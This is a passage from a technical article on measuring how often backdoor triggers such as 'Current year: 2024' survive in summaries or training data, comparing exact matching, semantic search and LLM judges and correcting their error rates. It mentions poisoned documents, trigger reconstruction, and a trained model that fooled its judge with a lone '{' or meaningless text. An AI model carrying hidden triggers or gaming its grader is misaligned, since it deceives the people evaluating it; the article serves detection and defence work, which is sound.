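For the exact matcher, this gives 0.12/0.4, or 30 percent. For the scorer, it gives (0.1276 − 0.12)/0.76, or 1 percent. The correction recovers the true rate in both cases, but it doesn't show which texts contain the missed triggers or which reports are false.

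The correction is valid only if the detector makes errors at the same rates in the texts of interest as in the labelled texts. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) consider the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity perhaps the largest barrier to using the estimator. The assumption of equal error rates is easy to violate for triggers, because an exact matcher's sensitivity is mainly the share of triggers that keep their wording. A sensitivity measured on lightly edited prompts would therefore be wrong for freely worded summaries.

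The formula also fails when *Se* + *Sp* = 1, because its denominator is zero. The detector then flags the same fraction of texts with the trigger as of texts without it, so its reported rate does not depend on prevalence. When *Se* + *Sp* is only slightly above 1, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in the reported rate causes a large error in the estimate.

Corrected rates can also fall below 0 or above 100 percent. If the scorer reported the trigger in 10 percent of texts, the corrected rate would be −2.6 percent. A detector with a false-positive rate of 12 percent should report the trigger in at least 12 percent of texts on average, so either chance lowered the count or the assumed false-positive rate is wrong. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero. This is reasonable for a final figure, but researchers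 should also publish the negative value, because it may indicate that the validation data don't match the texts being measured.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the detector's average error on labelled texts from the reported rate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that its estimates vary less than Rogan and Gladen's in large samples if the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts of interest. The balanced set above is not such a sample. The scorer's 12 misses and 12 false alarms on it cancel, so its average error is zero, and the method would leave the reported rate at 12.8 percent although the true rate is 1 percent. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan and Gladen's correction still works when prevalence differs between the labelled texts and the texts of interest, provided that sensitivity and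 specificity stay the same.

### Why errors need not cancel in a comparison

Researchers often want to compare two rates, for example before and after a defence. It is tempting to think that a detector's errors cancel because they affect both. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions, then

$$A_1-A_2=(Se+Sp-1)(p_1-p_2).$$

The false alarms do cancel here, but the difference still shrinks. The scorer would report a true difference of 10 percentage points as 7.6.

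If one condition produces more reworded triggers, exact matching is less sensitive in that condition, and the comparison can rank the conditions in the wrong order. In the following hypothetical example, one summariser mostly copies old messages and the other mostly rewords them. The exact matcher raises no false alarms.

| | Copying summariser | Rewording summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that keep the trigger's meaning | 50% | 70% |
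| Sensitivity of exact matching | 90% | 30% |
| Reported rate | 45% | 21% |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity, 60% | 75% | 35% |
| Corrected with each summariser's own sensitivity | 50% | 70% |

The rewording summariser preserves more triggers than the other summariser but appears to preserve fewer than half as many. Correcting both rates with the average sensitivity widens this false gap from 24 to 40 points.

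In the Llama-2 experiment on planted refusals, exact matching lost sensitivity in this way after the researcher disabled 32 attention heads, and it detected only about two thirds of the refusals.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an LLM judge rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, for which *Se* + *Sp* − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

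No formula could fully compensate for such an inaccurate judge. Measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model removed the confident error, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, also using separate labels for each model, got the direction right but put the difference at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends checking whether *Se* + *Sp* − 1 differs between the conditions. This check can expose a problem but can't rule one out. On mathematics questions, for example, the confidence interval for the difference included zero, but the raw scores still differed clearly between two models that were almost equally accurate.

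### Validating a detector

To measure a detector's sensitivity, researchers need texts known to contain the trigger, including exact copies, paraphrases and translations. If a language model writes the paraphrases, people should check that each one keeps the trigger's meaning. Labeling texts this way establishes what they mean, but not how the trigger affects a model.

Measuring specificity requires two kinds of trigger-free text. Trigger-absent twins show how often ordinary surrounding text causes a false alarm. Near misses, such as "Current year: 2023", "The current year is not 2024" and "The hotel has 2024 rooms", show whether the detector can tell the trigger from similar statements.

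A detector's measured specificity depends on the mix of trigger-free texts it is tested on. Suppose a detector flags 0.1 percent of ordinary texts and 30 percent of near misses. On a validation set with equal numbers of both, its specificity is about 85 percent. If near misses make up only 2 percent of trigger-free texts in real use, its specificity is 99.3 percent. Researchers should measure each type separately and weight the results by how common the types are in the data they want to search. They should do the same for sensitivity, using copies and paraphrases of the trigger.

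Setting the threshold and testing the detector also require separate data. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) did this for a detector of benchmark questions in programming data, using 225 labelled pairs of tasks to choose thresholds and another 540 for the final test. Two people labelled each pair independently and then discussed their disagreements. However, every pair came from a pool with an embedding similarity above 0.5, so the test doesn't measure how many matching tasks fall below that value.

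Splitting the data leaves less for choosing the threshold, which is a problem when labels are scarce. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* avoids a split by using the target specificity as the estimate, but this doesn't test whether the detector reaches the target. If researchers split the data, they should keep each text's twin and paraphrases in the same part. Otherwise the final test will contain near copies of texts that influenced the threshold.

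### Confidence intervals

Uncertainty in a corrected rate comes from the texts searched and from the labelled texts. If a researcher searches *n* texts and has *m*₁ labelled texts with the trigger and *m*₀ without, the approximate variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{A(1-A)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}\right].$$

Suppose the hypothetical exact matcher flags 12 percent of 1,000 texts. If its sensitivity were known to be exactly 40 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 25 to 35 percent. If the 40 percent were instead estimated from finding 20 of 50 labelled triggers, the interval would run from 19 to 41 percent. Searching a million texts would hardly narrow the second interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 labelled triggers.

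*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several common intervals that treat sensitivity and specificity as known, which makes them too narrow when those values come from a small validation set. The formula above can also give too narrow an interval, because its last term becomes zero if a detector raises no false alarms on the labelled texts. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each labelled group. With 100 trigger-free texts and no false alarms, their method gives an interval of 18 to 41 percent for the example.

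When triggers are rare, uncertainty in the detector's specificity matters most. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected rate was 2.4 percent, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with almost no infections. About 80 percent of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Testing a trigger detector on only 32 ordinary prompts would leave the corrected trigger rate similarly uncertain.

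Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two groups. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the best ratio of trigger-free to triggered texts is roughly 1/*A* − 1. For a detector that flags 12.8 percent of texts, this is about seven trigger-free labels for each triggered one.

Researchers can also resample their data to obtain an interval for the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of the same paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87.1 percent and its specificity 96.8 percent. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing the papers, sensitivity and specificity. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. A study of triggers that takes several texts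 from each conversation should likewise resample whole conversations.

Sometimes it is better to drop the detector and count triggers by hand in a random sample, because this gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. When sensitivity and specificity are both 88 percent, the corrected detector is more precise only for true rates between 24 and 76 percent, according to the formula of Lee and colleagues, even if the detector can search unlimited texts.

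### Exact matching first, then a judge

Two detectors can make up for each other's weaknesses. One arrangement accepts every exact match and sends all other texts to an LLM judge. If *Se*ₑ and *Sp*ₑ describe the exact search, and *Se*ⱼ and *Sp*ⱼ the judge's performance on the texts that the search leaves over, the combination has

$$Se=Se_e+(1-Se_e)\,Se_j,\qquad Sp=Sp_e\,Sp_j.$$

The combination finds at least as many triggers as the exact search but adds the judge's false positives. The judge also can't correct the exact search's false positives, such as quotations of the trigger, because it isn't run on those matches.

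The closest measurements come from mathematics, where a program checks whether a model's answer equals the correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested programs that compare answers by fixed rules. These programs rarely accept a wrong answer but may reject "45°" when the expected answer is "π/4". The researchers sent the rejected answers to various judges. The results below are from Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their four mathematics datasets.

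| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| Small general judge alone | 94.8% | 72.1% |
| Rules, then small general judge | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| Rules, then judge trained for the task | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The rules helped the small judge considerably, because on its own it rejected many correct answers that the rules would have accepted. In a less uniform dataset, with questions from physics, finance and other fields, the three rule-based programs recognised only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. Free paraphrases of a trigger are probably more like the answers in this second dataset.

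*StudyBench* (2026) shows how much a second stage can change a measured rate. Its rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers to scientific problems, or 11 percent. A judge then accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981, which raised the total to 37 percent. Assuming the judge made no errors, the rules had found 30 percent of the correct answers. If the judge wrongly accepted 5 percent of incorrect answers and missed no correct ones, that figure would be about 33 percent.

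Running the matcher before the judge saves little computation. The judge in *StudyBench* still had to read 89 percent of the answers. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the hypothetical exact matcher would leave 99.6 percent of the texts for the judge.

### A broad semantic search, then a judge

The other arrangement reverses the roles. A cheap semantic search with a low threshold selects candidates, and a judge accepts or rejects each one. With *Se*ₛ and *Sp*ₛ for the search, and the judge's performance measured on the selected texts,

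$$Se=Se_s\,Se_j,\qquad Sp=1-(1-Sp_s)(1-Sp_j).$$

Following the semantic search with the judge raises fewer false alarms than the search alone, but the judge can't recover a trigger that the search missed. The table shows a hypothetical collection of 10,000 texts, of which 100 contain the trigger. The search selects 90 percent of the texts with the trigger and 5 percent of the others. Of the texts it is given, the judge accepts 90 percent of those with the trigger and 2 percent of those without it.

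| Method | Triggers found | False alarms | Texts the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching alone | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 90 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Exact matching, then judge on the rest | 94 | 198 | 9,960 |
| Semantic search, then judge on the hits | 81 | 10 | 585 |

Semantic search followed by a judge costs far less, and 89 percent of its reports are correct, compared with 32 percent for exact matching followed by a judge. But the 89 percent figure may be too high, because the texts that a semantic search selects by mistake are mostly near misses, which are harder to judge than random texts. If the judge wrongly accepted 20 percent of these mistaken selections, there would be 99 false alarms and only 45 percent of the reports would be correct.

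Spiesberger and colleagues used this arrangement to search Olmo's training data for benchmark questions. Computing embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100 processors. The number of candidates strongly affected sensitivity. The most similar training text was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems, but 75.9 percent had a duplicate among the 100 closest matches. The first judge also missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which one task covered the other.

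They call their rates lower bounds because of these misses, but false matches can raise the rates. If the first judge wrongly accepted 5.5 percent of unrelated pairs, the highest rate in their validation, and its errors were independent, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would almost certainly have at least one false match. Even if the second judge removed 90 percent of these false matches, 42 percent of such problems would still have at least one. Their rates are therefore lower bounds only if the second judge removed nearly all false matches.

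Some projects limit the judge's work further. Di and colleagues reject pairs below one similarity threshold, automatically accept those above a higher one, and send only the pairs in between to a language model. Automatic acceptance is risky for triggers because an embedding model may rate "Current year: 2023" as very similar to "Current year: 2024". In *IronLLM* (2026), a judge checks every pair with a similarity above 0.8, and people then inspect the results.

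Checking only the hits measures precision but not sensitivity, since nobody sees the triggers the search missed. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* discusses the same problem in medicine, where doctors often confirm only positive results. Researchers can estimate sensitivity by also labelling a random sample of the rejected texts, although the sample must be large if triggers are rare. Without this sample, they can still compare the sensitivity of two searches of the same texts. If people confirm 40 triggers from one search and 90 from the other, the second is 2.25 times as sensitive in that collection, however many triggers both missed.

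### Which detector suits which task

An exact search of the decoded final tokens is the best way to confirm that a fixed string has reached a model, and its result usually needs no correction. A semantic detector would only add errors, because the question is whether particular characters arrived.

Measuring whether a natural-language trigger survives a summary requires a judge that is asked a precise question, such as whether the summary states or implies that the current year is 2024. An exact search of the same summaries shows how many kept the original wording. If the study compares several summarisers, people should label a random sample of each one's summaries and use it to correct that summariser's rate. If there are only a few hundred summaries, they may as well label all of them.

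In a large training set, even a very specific detector can raise too many false alarms. Suppose 250 of ten million documents are poisoned, and a detector flags all of them along with 0.1 percent of the rest. Only 2.4 percent of the roughly 10,250 flagged documents would be poisoned. If a second-stage judge removed 98 percent of the false alarms and kept every poisoned document, about 450 documents would remain, few enough for people to read. The first stage should combine an exact search for known strings with a semantic search for reworded versions, since an embedding may miss a short verbatim trigger in a long document.

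Reconstructed triggers need a behavioural test, which is how Bullwinkel and colleagues decided whether their scanner had found a working trigger. There are usually few candidates, so the tester can run each on many prompts. String similarity is useful as a separate measure of whether the search recovered the original wording. If a judge identifies the payload, the judge's errors affect the attack success rate as they would any other measured rate, so the tester should check the judge separately on answers to prompts with and without the candidate.

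A judge needs additional checks if its verdicts also train a model to propose triggers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a model that learned to fool its judge with a single "{" or long stretches of meaningless text. *StudyBench* uses only fixed rules as a training reward and keeps the judge for the final evaluation. Rules may not be enough if the payload has no fixed wording, and people should then regularly read a sample of the rewarded answers.
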